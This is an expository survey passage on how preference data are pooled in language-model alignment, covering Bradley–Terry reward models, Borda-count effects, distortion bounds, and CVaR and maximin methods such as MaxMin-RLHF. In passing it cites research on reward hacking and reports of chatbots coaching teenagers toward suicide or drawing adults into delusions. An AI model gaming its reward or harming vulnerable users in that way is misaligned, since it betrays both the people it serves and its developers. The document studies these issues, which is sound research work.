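If we divide the numbers in the table by ten and read them as chances of survival, the scores are about 0.47 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.50 for C, so B ranks first. If a disaster halves everyone's chances, the scores become 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25, so A ranks first. CVaR scales with everyone's utilities, so halving them would not change its ranking.

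Echenique and colleagues also describe rules that give the worst off more priority as overall welfare falls, and they cite governments that shifted education spending towards vulnerable students in a crisis. Both kinds of rule satisfy a consistent set of axioms, so a developer must decide on other grounds whether hard times justify more or less priority for the worst off.

The third option is a public procedure. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that developers should combine people's preferences through an explicit rule that others can inspect, debate and change. Freedman's system fits a separate reward model to each person's judgments. This "jury" of models ranks candidate responses, and a voting rule selects the winner. The developer can update the jury as values change without retraining the language model. In tests with simulated people from different centuries,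 both the jury's make-up and the voting rule substantially affected the results.

Ranking the candidates avoids comparing utilities, but it discards how much each person stands to gain or lose. Nine of the ten people in the table rank A first, so a majority vote selects A however badly person 10 fares under it. Letting the same ten people vote on q would not help if they had already seen the table, since the nine would vote for a value above 0.233. A vote on q is more likely to reflect people's views about fairness if they vote before knowing which policies are available and who would lose under each, and if the result applies to many later decisions. The voters would also need to know the units, baseline and groups, because the same q can select a different policy when any of these changes.

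## Preference data that mix uncertainty with disagreement

So far, the table has supplied a number for every person or hypothesis. Developers of language models have to estimate such numbers, usually from people's choices between two responses. Those choices mix mistakes with real disagreement, and the usual estimation method doesn't separate the two.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response a has a utility u(a), and a judge prefers a to b with probability

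e<sup>u(a)</sup> / (e<sup>u(a)</sup> + e<sup>u(b)</sup>) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>)

Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Engineers fit a reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70% of the judges prefer a to b, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

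Preference datasets usually don't record who made each comparison, so under the Bradley–Terry model a seven-to-three split gives a score gap of 0.85 whether every judge is unsure or two groups firmly disagree. As *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out, the model can express disagreement only by shrinking this gap, so it can't distinguish a mild shared preference from a strong conflict. Freedman's separate reward models avoid this problem because the dataset records who made each comparison.

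### An unintended voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the utility of a response as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and ask what a reward model learns when its only input is a. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any response any score. They prove that the learned scores then rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning a comparison.

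Suppose policies A, B and C from the table are three responses, and its ten people are judges who never make mistakes. A wins 90% of its comparisons with B and with C, and B wins 90% of its comparisons with C. The Borda counts are 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C, so A ranks first. A would still rank first if it gave person 10 a utility of −1,000.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Consider three other responses and two groups of judges:

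| Share of judges | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

X has the highest mean and wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, but Y has a higher Borda count because everybody prefers it to Z. If the developer leaves Z out of the comparisons, X ranks first. The ranking of two responses therefore depends on which other responses the judges saw.

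Siththaranjan and colleagues give another way to calculate the Borda count that helps explain these results. A response's score is the proportion of all responses that a judge considers worse than it, counting ties as half, averaged over judges. This in effect replaces utilities with ranks, which puts all judges on a common scale and makes very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in a mean of utilities. This hurts a minority with a lot at stake, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

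Pooling does no harm if the hidden context is only noise. If judges' deviations from the mean utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by expected utility. Random lapses of attention may produce such deviations, but differences in what people want usually don't, because they affect some responses much more than others.

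### The grant example and the average

Suppose that when the college assistant includes the grant information, 80% of students each lose 1 unit of utility and the other 20% each gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of students prefer answers without the information, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

If the gain were 2 instead of 10, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right, but the votes would be the same. A method that uses only these votes must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares would recover that ranking, provided the ratings are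 utilities on a common scale.

Real judges are inconsistent, and their inconsistency gives some information about how much they care. A student with little at stake sometimes chooses the worse response, while one with a lot at stake rarely does. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how much this information helps. It gives each user a separate Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1. A parameter β, the same for all users, multiplies the difference in utility between two responses, so a higher β means more consistent choices.

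To fit the grant case to this scale, suppose the 20% value the information at 1 and the alternative at 0, while the 80% value the information at 0 and the alternative at 0.1. The stakes are still ten to one. The average utility is 0.2 for the information and 0.08 for the alternative.

| β | Students who need the grant choosing the information | Other students choosing it | All students choosing it |
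|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 53% |
| 5 | 99% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 27% | 42% |
| no wavering | 100% | 0% | 20% |

At β = 1 the information correctly wins, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps and the vote follows the average utility. For large gaps the curve flattens, so a student who cares ten times as much can't have a choice probability ten times as far above 50%. More consistent judges therefore make the pooled result worse here.

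### How much average utility is lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. The grant example at β = 5 is close to their worst case. If there are many alternatives to the grant information and every student values all of those alternatives equally, every comparison is close to 50–50. No method can then identify the valuable response, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of the others.

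By adjusting the stakes and the size of the minority, they show that with many possible responses no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

which is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. This holds even with infinitely many users if each makes one comparison. If users make more, a method could in principle use the pattern of each person's answers to find the minority. The bound still applies to methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other one, and RLHF is among them.

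How close RLHF comes to the bound depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound, about 6.4 at β = 5, but with the penalty it can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a response c that the starting model almost never produces. A large majority of people value c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0, and a tiny minority value only b. Because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so the reward model scores b above a. The penalty prevents training from making c common, so the language model ends up producing b, although a is far better on average.

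*Nash learning from human feedback* is an alternative that doesn't use a reward model. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the bound above, regardless of which pairs the judges compare or how strict the limit on drift is.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues assess RLHF more favorably. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses judges compare and those the starting model produces. They measure this mismatch by B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two distributions. If a response is up to twenty times as common among the comparisons as in the model's output, B is about 3. In a representative range of penalties, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times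 B. With no mismatch, it is of order β, the best possible apart from a constant factor. Their analysis covers RLHF with *reward clipping*, which limits how extreme the learned scores can be.

A developer can therefore avoid the worst losses by asking people to compare responses that the model produces. This makes RLHF a reasonable way to maximize average utility, though at β = 5 even the best method can lose more than half of that utility. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to each group on a chosen list, for systems that can give different groups different answers.

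Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every utility in the last version of the grant example raises the averages to 1.2 and 1.08. Leaving out the information is still a mistake, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.1.

### Comparisons cannot show who is worst off

The problem is more serious for tail objectives. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the probability of each choice that person makes also stays the same. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one response is for a student than another, but not how well off the student is under either.

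Suppose the high-income students start at a utility of 20 and fall to 19 if the assistant mentions the grant, while the low-income students start at 0 and rise to 10. The gaps are the same as before. The table shows CVaR at q = 0.2 for this version and for three ways of measuring gains.

| What the numbers measure | Informing: 80% / 20% | Omitting: 80% / 20% | CVaR of informing | CVaR of omitting | Better |
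|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gain over omitting | −1 / 10 | 0 / 0 | −1 | 0 | omitting |
| gain over informing | 0 / 0 | 1 / −10 | 0 | −10 | informing |
| gain over a coin toss between them | −0.5 / 5 | 0.5 / −5 | −0.5 | −5 | informing |
| level of well-being | 19 / 10 | 20 / 0 | 10 | 0 | informing |

A developer who regards leaving the information out as the default would naturally choose the first row. The worst-off fifth are then high-income students who each lose 1 unit, so a developer using CVaR would leave the information out for any q below 0.88. If outcomes are measured by levels instead, the worst-off fifth are the students who need the grant, and the developer would include the information at every q. The average gain is 1.2 in all four rows.

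Different levels could also give the opposite result. If the 80% fell from 5 to 4 and the 20% rose from 10 to 20, maximizing CVaR at q = 0.2 would mean rejecting the information, and the comparisons would still look the same.

The coin-toss baseline comes from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They define a person's welfare as the utility a model provides beyond choosing at random between the two options. This lets them calculate everyone's welfare from comparisons alone, and it makes maximizing average welfare a simple optimization problem. Another of their methods, maximin on gains, maximizes the smallest welfare. When two groups want opposite things, this method returns the baseline. For example, if the assistant faces only the grant question and is allowed to randomize, the method selects a coin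 toss, because any other choice makes one group worse off than a coin toss would.

More comparisons per person help with part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues give an example where one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The average is 2 either way, but an egalitarian prefers the first. One comparison per person can't distinguish an evenly split population from an indifferent one. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can reveal the different types of voter under mild conditions, and so can asking people to pick the best of three. How long people take to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

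But knowing every type's gaps isn't enough to determine which response an egalitarian prefers. Suppose instead that the first response is worth 1 to half the people and 3 to the rest, and the second is worth 2 to everybody. Each person's gap is the same as in the original example, but the egalitarian now prefers the second response. If we subtract 1 from all these numbers, then whichever response a method picks, there is a population in which somebody gets 0 when everyone could have had 1. So a method that always picks a single response has unbounded distortion under maximin, even if everyone makes unlimited comparisons.

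Preference data also leave the units of utility uncertain, because a careful judge with a mild preference can give the same pattern of answers as a careless judge with a strong one. The Bradley–Terry model measures each person's utility relative to the noise in that person's answers, so treating the units as equal across people assumes that everyone is equally careful.

Economists had already studied how such gaps in information limit the choice of welfare function. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) traces this work to Amartya Sen, who showed that Arrow's impossibility result changes once some comparisons of welfare between people are possible. Later theorems established which welfare functions each kind of comparison allows. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) applies these theorems to households that sell electricity and must sometimes cut back. It finds full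 comparability hard to justify without calibrating in detail what energy is worth to each customer, and a chatbot's developer usually knows even less about its users.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* supplies some of the missing information by adding two labels to each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. If the utilities of a response follow a bell curve, the proportions of labels that put it above each threshold determine the curve's mean and spread. For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of the labels put a response above the first and 50% put it above the second. The mean must then be 1, because half the curve lies above that point, and the standard deviation must also be 1. In the experiments, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. These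 labels determine the level of a response's quality, but not the level of a person's well-being. To learn that the students who need the grant start at 0, someone would have to ask about their lives.

### A distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each response a whole distribution of utilities. One version uses a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The other assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced values. Both learn from ordinary comparisons, without knowing who the judges were. In the bell-curve version, the probability that a beats b is

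Φ( (μ<sub>a</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>) / √(s<sub>a</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup>) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A response that often beats strong rivals but also loses to weak ones gets a large s.

In a synthetic test, each response was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everybody's utility was a. At 0.8 and above, utility was either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss, so the expected utility was still a. The scores from standard training followed the Borda count. That count works out to about 0.89 for a = 0.79 and only 0.53 for a = 0.95. Distributional learning correctly gave responses above 0.8 a wide spread of scores.

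The method can also estimate how much of the variation in utility comes from hidden context. For the bell-curve version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation when all the judges assessed helpfulness, and 77% when all assessed harmlessness. Combining the two sets of judgments lowered the figure to 53%. A low figure can be a sign that a dataset contains a conflict, but it doesn't identify the conflict.

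Adding a constant to every mean in these distributions doesn't change any comparison, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same factor. These changes don't affect which of two responses has the better low quantile, but because of them an absolute safety threshold is meaningless without anchors. The formula also treats the utilities of a and b as independent, as if a different judge had assessed each one, so it can't show whether the people in the tail for one response are also in the tail for the next. An assistant that always chooses a response with a good low quantile could disappoint different people each time or the same few people every time.

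### What the low quantile is a tail of

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether caution about these distributions makes a reward model safer. In their dataset, judges had picked the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless reply in the other half. The researchers then gave each trained reward model pairs of one safe and one harmful reply and counted how often it scored the harmful one higher. The cautious versions scored each reply by the 0.01-quantile of its distribution. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model's scores matched the judges' choice of the more helpful reply to an ordinary request.

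| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean score | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, low quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed list of values, mean score | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed list of values, low quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

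With the fixed list of values, scoring by the low quantile instead of the mean lowered the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy. Compared with standard training, it roughly halved the rate but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. The test measured how the reward models ranked replies and did not involve training a chatbot on the cautious scores.

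A 0.01-quantile, which is the value at risk at q = 0.01, can also serve as a welfare function. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) considers a planner who ranks policies by a chosen quantile of people's utilities. Readers may be tempted to take the safety result as evidence that caution protects a minority of one in a hundred people.

But the two sets of preferences in this dataset came from different instructions to the judges, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each instruction accounted for half of the comparisons, so if we ignore noise, every quantile below one half is the lower of a reply's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The cautious model therefore came close to applying maximin to two goals that the developer already had. The same judge could have given the "helpful" answer under one instruction and the "harmless" answer under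 the other without changing her mind, and she would lose nothing if one goal overrode the other.

If the developer has recorded which instruction each judge followed, training two reward models and taking the lower score is more direct than distributional learning. The result is still valuable because distributional learning can do something similar without that record. This test can't show whether it would protect a small group of people. A group that makes up 2% of the judges would barely widen a bell curve, and its members would have to be on the losing side of the same comparisons often enough to affect what the model learns.

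Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, deliberately treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. They study whether pooled training at least respects unanimity, so that a reply that is better on every principle gets a higher reward. The Borda count has this property, but the theorem that links it to reward models assumes that the model can give any reply any score. A model with a limited set of possible scoring rules fits the comparisons that are common, or between very different replies, at the expense of the rest, and can end up giving a higher reward to a reply that is both less helpful and more toxic. They prove that this can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some simple neural networks. For linear reward models, they restore unanimity in an idealized setting by spreading the comparisons evenly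 over all kinds of difference between replies, which suggests that choosing the data well may matter as much as choosing the formula.

### Limited data and lasting disagreement

Statisticians distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data of the same kind doesn't remove. If 70% of a sample of ten judges prefer a response, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 judges it is about half a point, but 30% of them still disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their distributions describe hidden context, not a shortage of data.

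*RewardUQ* (2026) separates uncertainty from disagreement. It compares methods, such as ensembles, that measure only the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback, and it classes the bell-curve models as measuring aleatoric uncertainty. Each method gives every reply a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction comparing two replies counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the results most.

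The distinction matters when applying CVaR to an ensemble. Given enough comparisons with a seven-to-three split, every member should learn the same score gap of 0.85. Their scores then hardly differ, so CVaR is almost equal to the mean at any q. This is reasonable if the members are reward hypotheses, because little uncertainty remains about the pooled score. But it doesn't protect the 30% who disagreed, because every member's score already combines their preferences with the majority's.

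Some methods assume that there is no lasting disagreement to protect. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, suppose that all judges observe one true reward and differ only in how rational they are. The probability that a judge prefers a to b is

σ( k · (r(a) − r(b)) )

where r is the true reward and k depends on the judge's background. A large k means a reliable judge, and a negative k means one who tends to choose the worse response. Their method estimates r and k together, works out a confidence interval for each reward, and selects the response with the highest lower limit. As the number of comparisons n grows, its expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

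This is a sensible way to handle judges with different expertise, but it could give badly wrong results in the grant case. Most students prefer to leave the information out, so the model would assign a higher reward to omitting it. If the recorded background includes family income, a negative k may best fit the low-income students' answers, and their votes for including the information would then count as evidence against including it.

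*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) merges the two kinds of uncertainty. Its method reduces the reward for an action when value estimates in an ensemble disagree about it or human annotators do, on the assumption that either disagreement suggests an error in the reward. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The feedback came from three simulated annotators, so there were no real people whose interests the discount could harm.

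With real students, the discount would again depend on the baseline. If each option is scored by its gain over omitting the grant information, the standard deviation across students is 4.4 for including the information and 0 for omitting it, so the discount counts against including it because it helps some students so much. If each option is scored by students' levels of well-being, the standard deviation is 3.6 with the information and 8 without it, so the discount favours including it.

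## Maximin and tail objectives in language-model training

Developers can train a language model to do better in its worst cases, but a case may be a reward hypothesis, a person, a group, a prompt or a reply. Suppose 80% of an assistant's users ask questions on which every reply scores 9, and the other 20% ask questions on which every reply scores 2. CVaR over users at q = 0.2 is 2, so a developer who maximizes it has to improve the replies to the 20%. If the developer instead takes CVaR over the possible replies to each question and then averages over questions, the score is 7.6 at every q, the same as the mean, because all replies to a given question score the same. This second objective therefore gives the 20% no extra weight.

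### What the tail is a tail of

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) maximizes the average reward of the worst-off group of judges. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) keeps this objective but estimates the groups' rewards differently. Group robust preference optimization (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) identifies the worst group by its training loss. Other methods apply tail objectives to replies rather than to groups. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies risk measures to an opposing policy's replies, while *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* applies CVaR to the model's own possible replies.

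| Tail of | Method | A bad case is | Bearing on fairness between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward hypotheses | BROIL, cautious reward-model ensembles | a low return if that hypothesis is correct | none, since at most one is correct |
| people | maximin on gains | a person who gains little | direct |
| groups, by reward | MaxMin-RLHF, SharedRep-RLHF | a group with a low average reward | direct between groups, none within them |
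| groups, by training loss | group robust preference optimization | a group whose choices the model predicts badly | direct only if loss tracks how well the group fares |
| hidden context | low quantile in distributional preference learning | a low score from whatever varied between judgments | only if the judges' interests varied |
| prompts | tail scores in tests of risk-sensitive games | a question that the model answers badly | only if different people ask it |
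| sampled replies | risk-averse and risk-conditioned RLHF | an unusually bad reply | none |
| opposing replies | risk-sensitive preference games | a rival reply that usually wins | none |

A tail objective over prompts or replies can still help a neglected group by coincidence, for instance if its members ask most of the questions that the model answers badly. But a developer would have to check who asked those questions to know whether it does.

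### The impossibility theorem behind MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with a group that has population share η. They compare the best policy for this group with the policy that RLHF produces from everybody's pooled comparisons. They score both policies by the group's own reward, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their theorem sets a lower limit on the difference:

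gap ≥ c · ε · (1 − η)

Here c depends on the reward model and the penalty, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities.

The limit exists because a pooled reward model fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by population share. If 80% of judges always pick one reply and 20% always pick the other, the model learns a probability of 0.8 for the first reply, which is 0.2 from the majority's probability of 1 and 0.8 from the minority's probability of 0. A policy trained on this reward is not quite best for either group, and it is much further from what the minority wants than from what the majority wants.

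The printed limit is too high because the last step of the proof squares the error in the reward function but leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared. Squaring that term as well gives a lower limit that is still above zero.

"Impossibility" is also a strong word for this result. The theorem compares RLHF with a policy made for one group, and no single policy can meet that standard for two groups whose best policies differ. MaxMin-RLHF produces a single policy too, so it can't meet the standard either. The theorem therefore supports having several policies at least as much as it supports maximin.

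### Finding the groups and raising the lowest

A developer using MaxMin-RLHF chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each judge to the reward model that makes that judge's recorded choices most probable. It then refits each model to the choices of its assigned judges and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The dataset has to record which comparisons came from the same judge, but needs no other information about the judges.

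The algorithm then adjusts the language model in small steps. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and changes the policy to raise that group's reward. As with any maximin rule, the result of this stage depends on the reward models' zero points but not on the groups' population shares.

The rule is ex ante because it takes the minimum after averaging over prompts and replies. Suppose one group likes only friendly replies and another likes only unfriendly ones, with equal strength. Ignoring the drift penalty, the best policy under this rule is to be friendly half the time, even though every reply disappoints one of the groups.

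### The experiments with MaxMin-RLHF

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated judges preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so the minority gained with little loss to the majority.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the judges by following written preferences. The judges came from three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. In the first pair, one group wanted explanations a child could follow, and the other wanted explanations only a PhD student could follow. The second pair differed over whether replies should be concise or thorough, and the third over whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. The algorithm sorted every judge into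 the right group by its fourth round.

Pooling made the reward model much less accurate for the minority. With equal numbers of child-level and PhD-level judges, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% and 70% of the two groups' choices. When child-level judges outnumbered PhD-level judges ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing.

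The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to those of the original Tulu2-7B. In the ten-to-one row, the second group in each pair is the minority.

| Training | Child-level | PhD-level | Concise | Thorough | Friendly | Unfriendly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% | 54.0% |
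| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% |

MaxMin-RLHF did much better for the minorities than the model trained on ten-to-one data. But Chakraborty and colleagues fitted its reward models to an equal mix of judges, so the fair comparison is with the middle row. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF raises the lower win rate in each pair by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 percentage points, and the overall average by 2.9. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain any one of these differences.

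The friendly and unfriendly win rates also add up to 113%. If GPT-4 compared the same replies for both groups, strictly opposite tastes would give a total of at most 100%, so part of the improvement probably came from qualities that both groups liked.

MaxMin-RLHF uses both separate reward models and maximin, while ordinary RLHF uses neither, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Training a third policy on the average of the same two reward models would help. If that policy did as well as the MaxMin-RLHF policy, the benefit would come from modeling each group's preferences separately rather than from maximin.

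### When the worst-off group is small

Maximizing the minimum reward over groups can help a small group only if that group's reward model is accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to parity between the groups only when the minority reached about 20%. The reward for a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons is poorly estimated, and giving it full weight in training does the same for its errors.

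SharedRep-RLHF adds a layer to the reward model, and all groups share this layer. It learns a small number of traits from the whole dataset, and the groups differ only in how much weight they put on each trait. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound on the error in each group's reward that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however small the group is. This can't hold in general, because a group with no recorded comparisons could have any weights. But sharing can still help, since the minority's comparisons only have to determine a few weights, not a whole reward function.

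They tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems, again with simulated groups. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For mathematics, both groups weighted correct answers at 20%. The majority put the remaining weight on brevity, and the minority put it on detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score.

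| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Maximin with the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

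Sharing helped the minority at every size in the review test. In mathematics it helped minorities of up to 10%, but separate reward models did better at 15% and 20%. A plausible explanation is that forcing the groups to share traits makes up for missing data but hurts once a group has enough data of its own. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. More data shouldn't lower the score, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

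These scores cover only the minority, so they don't show whether its gains came with losses for the majority. Both methods in the table use maximin, so comparing them also can't show whether maximin is better for the worst-off group than an average would be.

### The largest training loss

Group robust preference optimization builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Brodkey and colleagues describe how the group-robust version gives the language model a label for the user's group and minimizes the largest average loss of any group:

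min over π of max over k of L<sub>k</sub>(π)

Here π is the policy and L<sub>k</sub> is the DPO loss for group k. During training, the algorithm increases the weight of groups with large losses. Brodkey and colleagues object that this controls only the largest loss, so a group with a smaller loss can still be far from the best result it could have achieved.

The loss depends on how well the model predicts a group's choices, so the lowest achievable loss is higher for groups whose members disagree more. The group that appears worst off may therefore just be the one whose members disagree most. For example, if a group splits evenly on every pair, no model can bring its average loss below log 2, or about 0.69. If 95% of another group agree on every pair, that group's loss can fall to about 0.20. The largest loss is always at least 0.69, so reducing the second group's loss below 0.69 does not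 improve the objective, even though 0.69 is more than three times that group's minimum.

A sufficiently flexible model that receives the group label as input could serve each group as well as a separate model would, without trading one group's performance for another's. The minimax rule matters when the model's limited capacity forces that trade-off.

### Opposing replies and sampled replies

Horwitz and colleagues object that standard training aligns a model with a "fictitious average human" and neglects some users. They cite reports of chatbots that coached teenagers toward suicide or drew adults into delusions. They modify Nash learning from human feedback, which judges a reply by its average chance of beating the replies of an opposing policy. Their *risk-sensitive preference games* replace that average with a risk measure, such as CVaR or the entropic measure, which gives more weight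 to the opposing replies that are hardest to beat.

Horwitz and colleagues prove that one policy can train against a copy of itself even with a nonlinear risk measure, which could have required training two different policies against each other. This works because the risk measures they use are translation invariant. Their general framework allows risk measures over prompts, pairs of sampled replies, and groups such as annotators or harm categories, but their main analysis applies them only to the opposing replies.

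That tail can't protect a minority of users, because each chance of winning is already an average over people. Suppose the same 60% of people prefer reply a to every opposing reply. Its chance of winning is always 0.6, so its CVaR is 0.6 at every q, even though the other 40% are disappointed every time. Reply b gets 90% of the vote against half of the opposing replies and 30% against the rest. Its average chance of winning is also 0.6, but its CVaR at q = 0.5 is 0.3. A risk-averse player therefore prefers a, even if everyone prefers b to at least half of the opposing replies.

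In their experiments, Horwitz and colleagues used a dataset with labels for helpfulness and harm. A reply won only if a language-model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. They tested four sets of prompts: a random set, one where the helpfulness and safety labels conflicted, one with severe harms and one with mild harms. These sets represent types of prompts rather than groups of users. The table shows the win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each set.

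| Training objective | Random | Conflicting labels | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic measure, best setting | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR, setting 0.25 | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, setting 0.125 | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

The entropic measure improved the tail in all four sets. Both CVaR versions did better than the average on random prompts and those with conflicting labels, but slightly worse on the two sets sorted by harm. Each evaluation used 100 samples, so the worst eighth contains only about a dozen. The results suggest that some risk-averse training makes a model more reliable on difficult prompts, but they don't show which users benefit. Two other versions gave extra weight to groups during training, but those groups were also levels of harm.

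CVaR over sampled replies addresses the risk that a model happens to sample a bad reply to a given prompt. *Risk-averse RLHF*, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, fixes the tail fraction before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* makes the tail fraction an input, so one trained model can be more or less cautious on request. A small network converts the chosen fraction into a mixture of several sets of parameter changes. This method controlled the model's caution more reliably than describing the desired level in the prompt.

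As with BROIL, letting the user choose the tail fraction makes sense only if the user bears the risk, but a chatbot's reply can also harm someone else. This kind of caution also doesn't help a user whose questions always get mediocre replies, because the method averages over prompts.

### Different replies for different groups

A developer who knows which group a user belongs to may not need to compromise between groups. Suppose two equally large groups prefer different replies, and each gives its preferred reply a utility of 1 and the other reply 0. Any policy that treats both groups the same gives an average utility of 0.5. Giving each group its preferred reply raises the average to 1 without making anyone worse off.

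The problem becomes harder when groups overlap. A parent who is also a coffee expert belongs to two groups that may want different things. Learning a separate policy for every combination of groups is difficult because ten groups can produce about a thousand combinations, many with very little data. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues proposed *groupwise learning from human feedback*, which keeps one lottery over replies for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for all the groups they belong to, and each comparison updates the lotteries of all the judge's groups.

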